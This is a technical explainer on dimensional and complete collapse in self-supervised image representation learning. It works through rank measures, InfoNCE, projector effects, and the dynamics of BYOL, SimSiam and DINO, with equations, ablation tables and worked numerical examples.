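The effect of an absolute cutoff depends on whether it applies to singular values or eigenvalues. Touati and colleagues cite Lyle and colleagues' feature rank but count eigenvalues above 0.0001 instead of singular values. An eigenvalue of 0.0001 corresponds to a σᵢ/√N of 0.01, so the same ε would be a far looser cutoff for singular values. Any absolute cutoff also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying all the outputs of encoder A by 0.001 takes its count from 4 to 0 at ε = 0.01.

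The usual numerical definition of rank, which PyTorch uses by default, counts the singular values that satisfy

$$\sigma_i>\sigma_1\times\max(N,d)\times\epsilon$$

where ϵ is about 0.00000012 for 32-bit numbers. Moalla and colleagues class this rank as absolute, but its cutoff scales with the largest singular value, so it too is blind to overall scale. The cutoff also rises with the number of samples. With 25,600 samples it is 0.3% of the largest singular value. With a million samples, fewer than ImageNet contains, it is 12%. Encoder D's three weaker singular values are 10% of its largest, so the default rank of its output matrix would fall from 4 to 1 just because the sample grew. Computing the rank from the d-by-d covariance matrix avoids the dependence on N, but it squares the singular values, so weak directions drop below the rounding error sooner.

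Despite these differences, the measures often move together during training. Moalla and colleagues tracked five of them while training agents on Atari games and simulated robots with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. They correlated each pair of measures over time within each run, and the average correlations ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. The effective rank and the PCA rank were closely correlated, as were Lyle and colleagues' count and the PyTorch rank. The srank moved with the effective and PCA ranks in some of the robot runs, but with Lyle and colleagues' count and the PyTorch rank in the Atari games, even though its formula depends only on the relative sizes of the singular values.

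## Why does contrastive learning lose dimensions even though it pushes examples apart?

The two-view loss allows complete collapse because it never compares different pictures. Contrastive methods add that comparison. The most common contrastive loss, InfoNCE, sets a recognition task: given one view of a picture, find the other view among the other pictures in the batch. In the form that Jing and colleagues analyse, it is

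$$L=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\frac{\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2/2)}{\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_i'\rVert^2/2)+\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(-\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2/2)}$$

Here z_i and z_i' are the embeddings of two views of picture i, and z_j is the embedding of another picture in the batch. The loss falls when z_i and z_i' move closer together and when z_i and z_j move apart.

If the encoder collapses completely, every distance is zero and every exponential is 1, so each picture in a batch of N contributes ln N to the loss. For Jing and colleagues' batches of 4,096 pictures, that is 8.3, the same as random guessing. If the two views coincide and all other pictures lie at least 6 units away, each picture contributes less than 0.0001. A constant encoder therefore cannot minimise the loss, but the gradient there is still zero. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón,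 2025) proves that the version of InfoNCE that compares angles has stationary points wherever all embeddings are identical or lie on one line.

### Repulsion in few dimensions

The formula doesn't require the pictures to move apart in many directions. Suppose the encoder places the 4,096 pictures along a straight line, 6 units apart, with both views of each picture at the same point. Each picture then contributes only about 0.00000003 to the loss, which is almost perfect, even though the embeddings have rank one.

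Practical methods prevent this by dividing each embedding by its length, which puts all embeddings on a sphere of radius 1. Since the embeddings can no longer move far apart, extra dimensions become useful. These methods compare embeddings by their inner product, divided by a constant called the temperature. *Shared Gaussianization* (2026) splits this loss into an alignment part, which measures how far apart the two views are, and a uniformity part, which measures how evenly the embeddings cover the sphere. It proves that only a perfectly even spread over the sphere minimises the uniformity part.

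That preference for full dimension is weak, though. *Rethinking The Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines the usual measure of uniformity, the logarithm of the average of exp(−2‖z_i − z_j‖²) over all pairs. Appending zeros to every embedding changes no distance, so a 26-output encoder gets the same score as a 128-output encoder that produces the same 26 outputs and leaves the other 102 at zero. Complete collapse scores 0, while an even spread scores about −3.94 in 128 dimensions and −3.70 in 26. Using only 26 of the 128 dimensions therefore worsens the score by only 6% of the range between complete collapse and a perfect spread. This measure corresponds to a temperature of 0.25, and at 0.1 the drop is about 15%. A modest improvement in alignment can outweigh that drop.

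Contrastive learning loses dimensions in practice. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, using ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, with a two-layer projector. The spectrum dropped sharply, with some singular values falling to zero, even though every batch had thousands of pictures to push apart. *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025) compared SimCLR with a variant that learns a probability distribution for each picture instead of a single point. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the variant had nearly twice as many dominant components, so plain SimCLR had again left usable dimensions empty.

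### Strong augmentation

Jing and colleagues propose two mechanisms and derive both in small linear networks. In the first, the encoder is a single weight matrix W, so z = Wx, and the augmentation (the random alteration that produces a view) adds noise to the input. The gradient with respect to each embedding is a weighted sum of differences between embeddings, and each of those differences is W times a difference between inputs. W therefore factors out, and under gradient descent with very small steps it follows

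$$\frac{dW}{dt}=WX,\qquad X=\sum_{i}\sum_{j\neq i}p_{ij}(x_i-x_j)(x_i-x_j)^T-\sum_i(1-p_{ii})(x_i'-x_i)(x_i'-x_i)^T$$

The weight p_ij is picture j's share of the denominator for picture i. The first sum is a weighted covariance of the differences between pictures, and the second is a weighted covariance of the differences between views of the same picture.

If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0)e^{Xt}. Along an eigenvector of X with eigenvalue r, the weights change by a factor of e^{rt}. By t = 3, a direction with r = 1 has grown 20-fold, and a direction with r = −1 has shrunk to 5% of its initial size. X has a negative eigenvalue when, along some direction, views of one picture vary more than different pictures do. For example, if random colour shifts change a photograph's average colour by more than average colour differs between photographs, the direction that encodes average colour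 decays. Jing and colleagues simulated this with 16 inputs of equal variance, and some singular values of W vanished when they added strong noise to eight of the inputs.

### The loss near zero weights

In *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?*, Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues dispute this result for the same setting. They study the loss around W = 0, the point of complete collapse. Rotating all embeddings together leaves the loss unchanged, so the expansion of the loss in powers of W has no odd terms, and the quadratic term dominates close to zero. Small weights grow along directions where the loss curves downwards and return to zero where it curves upwards, which collapses those directions.

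For plain InfoNCE, the noise cancels out of the quadratic term. Suppose the pictures have variance a along one direction and the augmentation adds noise of variance c. The average squared difference is 2c between two views of one picture and 2a + 2c between views of different pictures. Near W = 0 all the shares p_ij are equal, so X is proportional to (2a + 2c) − 2c = 2a. This is positive for any noise strength, so the weight grows away from zero.

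Noise still limits how far the weight grows. For Gaussian data, the loss along one direction with weight w is, to fourth order,

$$L(w)=-a\,w^2+(a+c)^2w^4,\qquad\text{with its minimum at } w^2=\frac{a}{2(a+c)^2}$$

With a = 1, the best w² is 0.5 without noise, 0.125 at c = 1 and 0.005 at c = 9. Ziyin and colleagues trained a linear model on 32-dimensional Gaussian data and confirmed that the smallest singular values shrink with noise but never reach zero. But at c = 9 the direction has only 1% of the variance it would have without noise. On a plotted spectrum, that could easily be mistaken for collapse, so part of the disagreement may be about how small a singular value must be to count as zero.

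Common additions to the loss do cause exact collapse. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, eliminates every direction whose data variance is below the strength of the penalty. Fixing the length of the embeddings makes directions compete for a limited total variance. In Ziyin and colleagues' model of this, a direction survives only if

$$s_i+\frac{2}{d}>\bar s,\qquad s_i=\frac{a_i}{a_i+c_i}$$

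where d is the number of directions in use and s̄ is the average of s over them. Suppose 15 of 16 directions have no noise, and the last has noise a quarter as large as its data variance. Its s is 0.8 and the average is 0.9875. Since 0.8 + 0.125 is less than 0.9875, the direction collapses, even though its signal is four times stronger than its noise.

Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, find the same competition when they compute the best last layer for a network whose earlier layers are fixed, assuming Gaussian embeddings and very large batches. For each feature from the earlier layers, they divide its variance between views by its variance across the dataset. An algorithm called waterfilling then distributes a total variance of 1 in small portions, each to the feature where it lowers the loss most. With three features whose ratios are 0.1,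 0.3 and 1.5, and an inverse temperature of 1 in their notation, the features receive about 0.60, 0.40 and 0. The optimum itself lacks the third dimension, so longer training or a better optimiser would not restore it.

The paper acknowledges that fixing the earlier layers is far from practice, since contrastive learning is meant to train them. It also describes a case without this loss of dimensions. For circular crops, changes of brightness and contrast, and an idealised blur, a small network can compute features that none of these augmentations alters. The optimum then spreads its variance equally over those features. In this theory, dimensions disappear when the network cannot make its features unaffected by the augmentation.

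Losing a dimension can also be useful. Ziyin and colleagues multiplied the repulsive part of InfoNCE by a factor β. At β = 0.5, a direction collapses once its noise variance exceeds its data variance. They generated inputs with two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and a label that depended only on x₁. When both coordinates had equal noise, the collapse raised the error of a regression trained on the representations. When only x₂ had noise, the collapse removed that irrelevant coordinate and lowered the error. They conclude that collapse is neutral in itself, and that augmentations should target features the later task can ignore.

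### Two layers instead of one

Jing and colleagues' second mechanism, implicit regularisation, works without strong augmentation. Suppose X has only positive eigenvalues, so that a one-layer encoder would keep every direction, and split the encoder into two matrices, z = W₂W₁x. Each layer's update now depends on the other layer:

$$\frac{dW_1}{dt}=W_2^TW_2W_1X,\qquad \frac{dW_2}{dt}=W_2W_1XW_1^T$$

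Jing and colleagues prove that the layers align during training, provided their singular values are distinct. The strongest output direction of the first layer becomes the strongest input direction of the second, and so on down the list. Each matched pair of singular values then follows

$$\frac{d\sigma_1}{dt}=r\,\sigma_1\sigma_2^2,\qquad \frac{d\sigma_2}{dt}=r\,\sigma_2\sigma_1^2$$

where r is the value of X along that direction. If the two layers have equal singular values, both equations become dσ/dt = rσ³, with the solution

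$$\sigma(t)=\frac{\sigma_0}{\sqrt{1-2\sigma_0^2\,r\,t}}$$

With r = 1 and t = 0.4, a singular value that starts at 1 grows to 1/√0.2 = 2.24, while one that starts at 0.1 becomes 0.1/√0.992 = 0.100, so their ratio grows from 10 to 22. The embedding depends on the product of the two layers, where the ratio grows from 100 to 496. In a one-layer model, both values would grow by the same factor, e^{0.4} = 1.49, and their ratio would stay at 10.

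The weak direction has barely changed while the strong one grew, so it has collapsed only relative to the rest of the spectrum. Because the formula holds X fixed, it predicts that the strong value becomes infinite at t = 0.5. In real training, the shares p_ij fall as pictures separate, so X shrinks and growth slows. If that happens early enough, the weak direction stays near its small initial size. In Jing and colleagues' simulations with 16-by-16 matrices, adding more layers collapsed more dimensions, and inserting ReLUs between the layers had little effect on this pattern.

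Large update steps are another possible cause, which gradient flow leaves out because its steps are infinitely small. Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón placed 50 random points in 50 dimensions, with both views of each picture already at the same point, and moved the points by gradient descent on InfoNCE. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the points spread out. At a learning rate of 1, the repulsion overshot, the mean of the points shifted and they collapsed onto a single dimension. These rates do not transfer directly to real training, where the optimiser updates the network's weights instead of moving the embeddings directly.

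### What the projector changes

The spectra so far describe the embedding. Jing and colleagues also trained SimCLR with and without a projector and compared the spectra of the representation, the 2,048 numbers that ResNet-50 produces. The representation collapsed dimensionally without a projector but not with one, even though the embedding after the projector still collapsed.

They used their theory to predict how simple a linear projector could be. Since the preceding layer aligns itself with the projector, any rotation in the projector is redundant and a diagonal matrix should do. Since training drives the projector towards low rank, a fixed low-rank matrix should do as well. DirectCLR, their new method, combines both simplifications. It has no projector and applies InfoNCE to a fixed subset of the 2,048 coordinates, leaving the others out of the loss. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, linear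 probes on the representations gave these accuracies:

| Projector during training | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer nonlinear | 66.5% |
| None, with the loss on a fixed subset of coordinates (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |
| Fixed low-rank matrix | 62.3% |
| Trainable linear | 61.1% |
| Trainable diagonal | 60.2% |
| Trainable orthogonal | 52.2% |
| None | 51.5% |

The results with linear projectors fit the predictions. An orthogonal projector, which can rotate the representation but not weaken any direction, helps very little. A diagonal projector does almost as well as a full one, and a projector whose low rank is fixed in advance does slightly better than one that learns it.

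DirectCLR also prevented dimensional collapse in the representation, although most coordinates never receive a gradient directly from the loss. It can do this because a shortcut in ResNet-50 adds the last block's input to its output. The gradient passes back through the block to all 2,048 channels of its input, and the shortcut copies those trained channels into the representation. A probe restricted to the coordinates in the loss reached only 47.9% accuracy, so the remaining ones held useful information. Choosing a new random subset at every step reduced the full method's accuracy to 43.0%, which fits the idea that the layers need a fixed target to align with.

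Jing and colleagues note that the last block of the network in effect serves as a nonlinear projector, and that their theory cannot fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse. This is a large gap, because the nonlinear projector gives the best result in the table.

To find which layers lose rank, Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Without a projector, the encoder's last layer collapsed, but the layer before it had almost the same spectrum as with a projector. With a projector, the low values in the spectrum appeared in the projector's last layer. The drop in rank therefore seems to stay close to the layer where the contrastive loss is applied, and the projector moves that layer out of the part of the network that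 practitioners keep.

Manna and colleagues then added a penalty that keeps the rows of the last weight matrix perpendicular and of equal length. Without a projector, the penalty raised the singular values of the encoder's outputs on both CIFAR datasets, but accuracy rose only from 52.8% to 53.1% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.5% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary SimCLR with a projector reached 56.3% and 86.1%, which suggests that the projector does more than prevent weak directions in the last layer.

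A second explanation concerns what the projector filters out. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower bound on the information that the representation carries about later labels. The bound rises when the representation has more information about the contrastive task and falls when it shares more information with the embedding. Without a projector, the representation and the embedding are identical, so they share the maximum amount of information. Estimates of the bound correlated strongly with accuracy across SimCLR models with different projectors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the estimates use a substitute for mutual information, which is hard to compute exactly. *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) starts from linear contrastive models and finds that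 lower layers tend to hold less specialised representations, which help when the later task needs features that the contrastive loss gives little weight.

### From linear models to deep networks

The linear models show that these mechanisms can cause collapse, but not which of them caused the drop in the SimCLR spectrum. Jing and colleagues' proofs assume additive noise, no weight decay and embeddings of any length, whereas SimCLR crops and recolours images and normalises its embeddings. They expect strong augmentation to matter in nonlinear networks too, but what counts as strong would then depend on the network's capacity and on more than the variances of the data and augmentations.

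Ziyin and colleagues argue that their linear theory also applies to deeper networks, because rotational symmetry gives the loss the same form in the last layer's weights whatever network is beneath it. They tested this on a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10. They divided the singular values of the last weight matrix into a larger and a smaller half, rescaled each half and plotted the loss. As they strengthened the augmentation, the plots changed in the way the theory predicts for dimensional and then complete collapse. But the plots cover only two directions in the weights of one layer. The theory also describes where the minima are but not how training moves between them, so it does not cover implicit regularisation or large learning rates.

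The spectrum doesn't identify the cause either, because a near-zero eigenvalue at a layer's output can arise in several ways, as Manna and colleagues show. The layer's weights may have shrunk along that direction, the layer may respond only to input directions that the previous layer does not produce, or the two layers together may respond only to directions in which their input hardly varies. These cases look the same in the output covariance, and in some of them every earlier weight matrix has full rank. Telling them apart requires the weights and the covariance of each layer's input. Manna and colleagues leave the underlying cause of collapse to future work, and *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025), a study of models trained on paired data such as images and captions, calls identifying the causes "a major open problem".

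## When do methods without negative examples collapse?

Contrastive methods need a large batch of different pictures to push apart. In 2020, two non-contrastive methods, BYOL and SimSiam, dropped this comparison and still learned useful representations. Non-contrastive methods only pull together two views of the same picture, so a constant output achieves the lowest possible loss, as it did when Hua and colleagues trained on two views with nothing added. BYOL and SimSiam differ from that training mainly in how they update the network.

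### BYOL and SimSiam

*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) started from an experiment with a frozen network whose weights were random. A linear probe on this network reached 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet. They then trained a second network to predict the frozen network's outputs, and a probe on it reached 18.8%. Since predicting a poor target had produced a better network, that network could serve as the next target.

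BYOL turns this into a continuous process with two networks. The online network consists of an encoder, a projector and a further small network called the predictor. The target network has its own encoder and projector. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Make two views of each picture. Pass one through the online network to get a prediction and the other through the target network to get a target embedding.
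2. Scale both vectors to length 1 and compute their squared distance. Swap the views, repeat, and add the two losses.
3. Update the online weights θ by gradient descent. A stop-gradient treats the target embedding as a constant, so no gradient reaches the target network.
4. Move the target weights ξ slightly towards the online weights:

$$\xi\leftarrow m\,\xi+(1-m)\,\theta$$

The target network is an exponential moving average (EMA) of the online network. Grill and colleagues start the EMA coefficient m at 0.996 and raise it towards 1 during training. At 0.996, half of any gap between the two networks remains after about 170 steps. After training they keep only the online encoder, and a linear probe on a ResNet-50 encoder reached 74.3% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet.

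SimSiam, introduced in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020), is simpler. It uses the same encoder and projector for both views, with a predictor on one side and a stop-gradient on the other. The loss is the negative cosine similarity between prediction and target, which has a minimum of −1.

Both methods still allow the constant solution. If the encoder gives every picture the same vector c and the predictor maps c to itself, the loss is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. In BYOL, the target network then already matches the online one, so the averaging step doesn't change it.

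### DINO

DINO, the method of *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), also trains a student network to match an EMA copy of itself, the teacher. It has no predictor. Each network ends in K numbers, which a softmax turns into K probabilities, and the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for another view of the picture. The loss is the cross-entropy, which splits into two parts:

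$$H(P_t,P_s)=h(P_t)+\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\Vert\,P_s)$$

Here h is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities P_t, and the KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities P_s are from P_t. If both networks put all the probability on the same output for every picture, the entropy and the divergence are both zero. If both always return K equal probabilities, the loss is ln K, which is above the minimum of zero. Training can stay there too, because the teacher receives no gradient and the student already matches it.

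DINO applies two operations to the teacher's outputs. Centring subtracts a running average of the outputs over many pictures, which removes a large value that appears in the same output for every picture. Sharpening divides the outputs by a small number, the temperature, before the softmax. Suppose the teacher's temperature is 0.04 and the student's is 0.1, and a picture's first output exceeds its second by 0.1 after centring. The teacher gives the first output odds of 12 to 1, while the same difference in the student gives odds of 2.7 to 1. Training therefore pushes the student to enlarge the difference, but centring cancels any part of it that all pictures share.

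In the paper's tests, removing either centring or sharpening made the KL divergence fall to zero, which indicates a constant output. The teacher's entropy went to 0 without centring and to ln K without sharpening, so the two operations prevent opposite forms of collapse.

### Removing the parts one at a time

Both BYOL and SimSiam fail without some of their parts. The table shows linear-probe accuracies on ImageNet with ResNet-50, after 300 epochs for BYOL and 100 for SimSiam. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes gives 0.1%.

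| Variant | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| BYOL, complete | 72.5% |
| BYOL, current online weights as target (stop-gradient kept) | 0.3% |
| BYOL, no predictor | 0.2% |
| SimSiam, complete | 67.7% |
| SimSiam, no stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| SimSiam, no predictor | 0.1% |
| SimSiam, predictor frozen at random weights | 1.5% |

In Chen and He's run without a stop-gradient, the loss quickly reached −1, and the standard deviation of each output, measured after scaling the vectors to length 1, was zero. With the stop-gradient, the standard deviation stayed near 1/√d, which is 0.022 for their 2,048 outputs. Both runs used the same architecture and otherwise identical settings, including batch normalisation, so batch normalisation did not prevent the collapse.

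Low accuracy alone does not prove collapse. With the frozen predictor, the loss stayed high and training never converged. Removing batch normalisation from the projector and predictor lowered accuracy to 34.6%, a drop that Chen and He attribute to difficult optimisation.

Without a predictor, a stop-gradient doesn't prevent collapse when each view serves once as prediction and once as target, because it halves the gradient without changing its direction. It removes the gradient through the target from each of the two loss terms, and without a predictor the removed parts add up to the same total as the parts that remain.

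The target can apparently change quickly without causing collapse, as long as the predictor adapts fast enough. In the table, BYOL collapses without an averaged target, but Grill and colleagues later found that it reaches 66.5% without averaging if the predictor has a higher learning rate. SimSiam does not use an averaged target either.

### How an embedding direction survives or dies

Grill and colleagues give an informal reason why a good predictor helps. The best possible predictor returns the average target embedding given the online embedding, so its remaining error is the target variance that the online embedding leaves unexplained. A constant online embedding gives the predictor no information about the target, so the error equals the target's full variance. As long as the target still varies, discarding information from the online embedding can only raise the error.

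Chen and He suggest that SimSiam alternates between assigning a target vector to each image and fitting the network to those targets. They tested this by storing a moving average of each image's embeddings as its target, and reached 55.0% accuracy without a predictor. But they acknowledge that the hypothesis does not explain why collapse is prevented.

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, derived the dynamics for linear networks. A single direction shows the main effect. Let the input have variance 1 across pictures, and let each view add noise of variance σ². The encoder multiplies the input by w, the predictor multiplies the result by p, and the average loss is

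$$L=\tfrac12\,w^2\big[(p-1)^2+\sigma^2(1+p^2)\big]$$

The bracket is positive whenever the views contain noise, so ordinary gradient descent always shrinks w. With a stop-gradient, only the prediction side contributes to the update:

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=p\,w\,\big[1-(1+\sigma^2)p\big]$$

With the stop-gradient, w grows whenever p is between 0 and 1/(1 + σ²), because the stop-gradient removes the force that pulls the target towards zero. For σ² = 0.5 and p = 0.5, w grows at a rate of 0.125 with the stop-gradient and shrinks at a rate of 0.875 without it.

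Tian and colleagues extend this to many directions by assuming equal variance in every input direction, a symmetric predictor and a target that stays proportional to the online network. Under some further conditions, the predictor's eigenvectors line up with those of the embedding covariance. Each covariance eigenvalue s then evolves together with one predictor eigenvalue p:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=\alpha s\big[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p\big]-\eta p,\qquad \frac{ds}{dt}=2ps\big[\tau-(1+\sigma^2)p\big]-2\eta s$$

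Here α is the predictor's learning rate relative to the encoder's, η is the weight decay, and τ is the size of the target weights relative to the online weights, which is always 1 in SimSiam. Weight decay gradually ties the two eigenvalues together, so that s = p²/α. What remains is an equation for p with up to three equilibria:

$$p=0,\qquad p=\frac{\tau}{2c}\Big(1\pm\sqrt{1-\frac{4c\,\eta}{\tau^2}}\Big),\qquad c=1+\sigma^2$$

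For τ = 1, σ² = 0.5 and η = 0.05, the equilibria of p are 0, 0.054 and 0.612, and the middle one is unstable. A direction that starts at p = 0.07 grows to 0.612, while one that starts at 0.04 decays to zero. The same network can therefore keep some directions and lose others, which is dimensional collapse. Raising η above 0.167 makes every direction decay to zero.

Under these equations, the settings of these methods also involve trade-offs. A predictor that learns faster makes it easier to escape collapse, but since s = p²/α, learning very fast leaves the embedding small. Weight decay stops the final embedding from depending on its random starting point, but raises the threshold that a direction must exceed to avoid collapse. EMA keeps τ small while the encoder grows quickly, which helps the eigenvectors stay aligned, but it also raises the threshold, from 0.054 to 0.118 in the example when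 τ = 0.6.

Tian and colleagues tested the theory on real networks, where its assumptions don't hold exactly. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, BYOL with a symmetric linear predictor reached 75% accuracy with EMA and 37% without. As the theory predicts, raising the predictor's learning rate made the version without EMA work. Their DirectPred method computes the predictor from the eigenvalues of the embedding's correlation matrix (the covariance without subtracting the mean) instead of training it. After 300 epochs on ImageNet, DirectPred reached 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for a trained linear predictor and 72.5% for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor.

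One of their results is evidence against Grill and colleagues' idea that the predictor should always be near-optimal. Using the optimal linear predictor at every step gave only about 40% accuracy on STL-10, compared with 74–75% for a linear predictor trained by gradient descent.

### Training that minimises no function

Grill and colleagues suspected that BYOL does not perform gradient descent on any loss. Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) proved this for the squared-distance loss in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, for both stop-gradient and EMA. The proof holds for almost all data, under mild conditions on the network.

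The one-direction model shows the idea of the proof. If the updates followed the slope of some function, differentiating the update of w with respect to p would give the same result as differentiating the update of p with respect to w. With c = 1 + σ², α = 1 and a stop-gradient, the two derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\big[pw(1-cp)\big]=w-2cpw,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial w}\big[w^2(1-cp)\big]=2w-2cpw$$

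They differ by w, so no such function exists. The constant solution minimises the written loss, but training does not perform gradient descent on that loss, so it does not generally tend towards that solution.

Ponce and colleagues also prove that if training converges, it does not in general converge to the collapsed minimum. For linear networks, they drop several of Tian and colleagues' assumptions and show that ordinary gradient descent on the loss always drives the encoder to zero. In this setting, the non-collapsed equilibria of the stop-gradient and EMA methods are in general stable, so a network that starts close to one returns to it.

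These results don't rule out collapse, because in the linear case zero is also an equilibrium and the proofs don't show which one training will reach. Ponce and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs with a single input number and random settings. EMA reached a non-collapsed equilibrium in 92.8% of them and the stop-gradient in 82.0%, and the other runs went to zero. By their formula, about half of the settings in the sampled ranges have no non-collapsed equilibrium, so these percentages presumably exclude such settings.

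The theorem also assumes that training converges. It doesn't cover a set of runs that trained video models with each method for 300,000 steps, because the weights kept changing throughout. In those runs, classification accuracy rose at first, then levelled off with EMA and fell late in training with the stop-gradient.

### Slow collapse from a few inconsistent examples

Yao and colleagues study the vectors directly, without a network. As in their larger experiments, each sample's vector and its label's vector move towards each other. If every sample clearly belongs to one class, the vectors of each class settle at a separate point.

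They then add a small fraction r of "frustrated" samples, which the model cannot assign consistently to one class, and tie each of them to all the label vectors. A frustrated sample settles at the average v̄ of all the label vectors. Each label vector vᵢ settles at the average of its samples, so

$$v_i=(1-r)\,v_i+r\,\bar v$$

This gives vᵢ = v̄ for every class, so complete collapse is the only possible end state for any positive r, however few frustrated samples there are.

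Collapse can take a long time. When classes are large, samples approach their labels at a rate k, while the label vectors approach each other at about rk. With r = 0.05, collapse is 20 times slower than fitting. By the time the fitting error has shrunk to 1% of its initial value, collapse has reduced the distances between classes by only about a fifth.

Yao and colleagues saw a similar sequence in real networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on the training data rose quickly and then declined, while the loss kept falling. Weight decay did not cause the decline, because they trained without it.

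Adding a shared linear projector alone does not prevent this collapse. If a stop-gradient is also added, the equations allow end states in which the classes stay apart along some directions and merge along others. On MNIST, the stop-gradient kept accuracy high over 200 epochs, and the distances between label vectors levelled off above zero. Yao and colleagues caution that this was a single run and that rare collapses could still occur in longer training.

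The model uses class labels, which self-supervised training does not have. Yao and colleagues point out that treating each picture as its own class turns the setup into two-view learning. A frustrated sample would then be a view that the network cannot match to the picture it came from, such as a crop of plain sky. Their simple model does not measure how common such views are in practice.

### Partial collapse and network size

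Hua and colleagues made dimensional collapse visible by training a network with no predictor or stop-gradient and only two projector outputs. Plain training mapped all of CIFAR-10 to a single point, and a linear probe on the representation reached 28.6% accuracy. Batch normalisation without its learnable scale and shift spread the points along a line, and accuracy rose to 69.5%. Removing the correlation between the two outputs spread the points over the plane, and accuracy reached 72.5%. Removing correlations thus added 3 percentage points with two outputs, compared with nearly 14 with 128 outputs in their earlier results.

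Batch normalisation helped here but not in SimSiam without a stop-gradient because Hua and colleagues had removed its adjustable scale and shift. When they put these back, accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, because the learned scale can undo the normalisation.

Chen and He had found that SimSiam with ResNet-50 does not collapse. Li and colleagues tested smaller networks and found that this depends on size. They kept the SimSiam settings and gave every network 500,000 training steps. The linear probes on ImageNet gave these results:

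| Network | Outputs | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 25.6 million | 68.1% |
| 26 layers, wide output | 2,048 | 16.0 million | 61.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 11.7 million | 30.0% |
| 50 layers, narrow output | 512 | 31.9 million | 17.5% |
| ResNet-34 | 512 | 21.8 million | 16.8% |

Adding depth and parameters did not help when the output was narrow. Li and colleagues suspect that each narrow layer is another place where the network can lose information.

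They then trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 on 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ImageNet, for the same number of steps each time. They measured accuracy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a picture using the labels of the pictures with the most similar representations. ResNet-18 did best with 5% of the data and ResNet-34 with 10%. With more data, accuracy fell and then stayed roughly flat. Collapse followed a similar pattern. ResNet-18 lost about 80 of its 512 directions when trained on 5% of ImageNet or more, but none when trained on 1%.

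Based on these results, Li and colleagues tried a remedy that left the loss and the network unchanged. They split ImageNet into 100 chunks, trained on 40 of them one after another, discarding each when done, and then returned to ordinary passes over the whole dataset. This raised ResNet-18 by 18.3 points to 48.3% and ResNet-34 by 33.5 points to 50.3%, while ResNet-50 lost half a point. Just raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten epochs also improved ResNet-34, to 35.8%, so part of its original failure came from the optimiser settings.

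BYOL did not collapse with ResNet-18 and reached 47.6% without any change to the data order. Li and colleagues conclude that EMA matters for small networks, but large ones can do without it. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) studies joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which predict embeddings of hidden parts of the input, and models their training as a competition between a driving force and a decaying force. The driving force depends on how the views are made and how well predictor and target align, and the decaying force depends on the predictor's capacity and the covariance of the data. Training collapses when the decaying force is stronger. Across more than 800 configurations, the scale of the predictor and the amount of hidden input shifted this balance, while EMA only set the speed of the process. If that also holds for Li and colleagues' networks, BYOL with ResNet-18 may have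 been collapsing too slowly to notice during training, but no one has tested this.

In *CAPE* (2026), the representation of a model for planning robot actions also collapsed quickly when an EMA teacher replaced the contrastive loss. The paper suggests that the predictor learned to ignore the action and match the slowly changing target with a nearly constant output.

*LeVLJEPA* (2026) still uses the predictor and stop-gradient, adapting them to training on paired images and text. *LeJEPA* (2025) reports that earlier image methods fall to chance accuracy when the predictor and the teacher are removed, unless the loss has a separate term that controls the distribution of the embeddings.

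### What a falling loss can hide

In most of these experiments, choosing a model by its loss alone would have meant choosing the wrong one. Among Hua and colleagues' three 128-output networks, those with a higher final loss were more accurate. In Yao and colleagues' runs, the loss kept falling as accuracy declined. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the validation loss fell as the training set grew, even past the point where accuracy dropped. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the most accurate of the five ResNet-18s they compared had the highest validation loss.

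Overfitting does not explain this collapse. Li and colleagues' training and validation losses were almost identical on subsets containing at least 10% of ImageNet. A collapsed representation is easier to predict for new images as well as training images, so validation loss does not reveal the problem.

The loss helps predict probe accuracy when combined with a measure of collapse. Li and colleagues fitted a linear formula for probe accuracy to 22 SimSiam networks trained on different subsets of the data and in different data orders. The loss alone explained 6% of the variance in accuracy, the area under the explained-variance curve alone explained 21%, and the two together explained 95%. According to the formula, a network whose loss is 0.05 lower but whose area is 0.1 larger should be two to three points less accurate.

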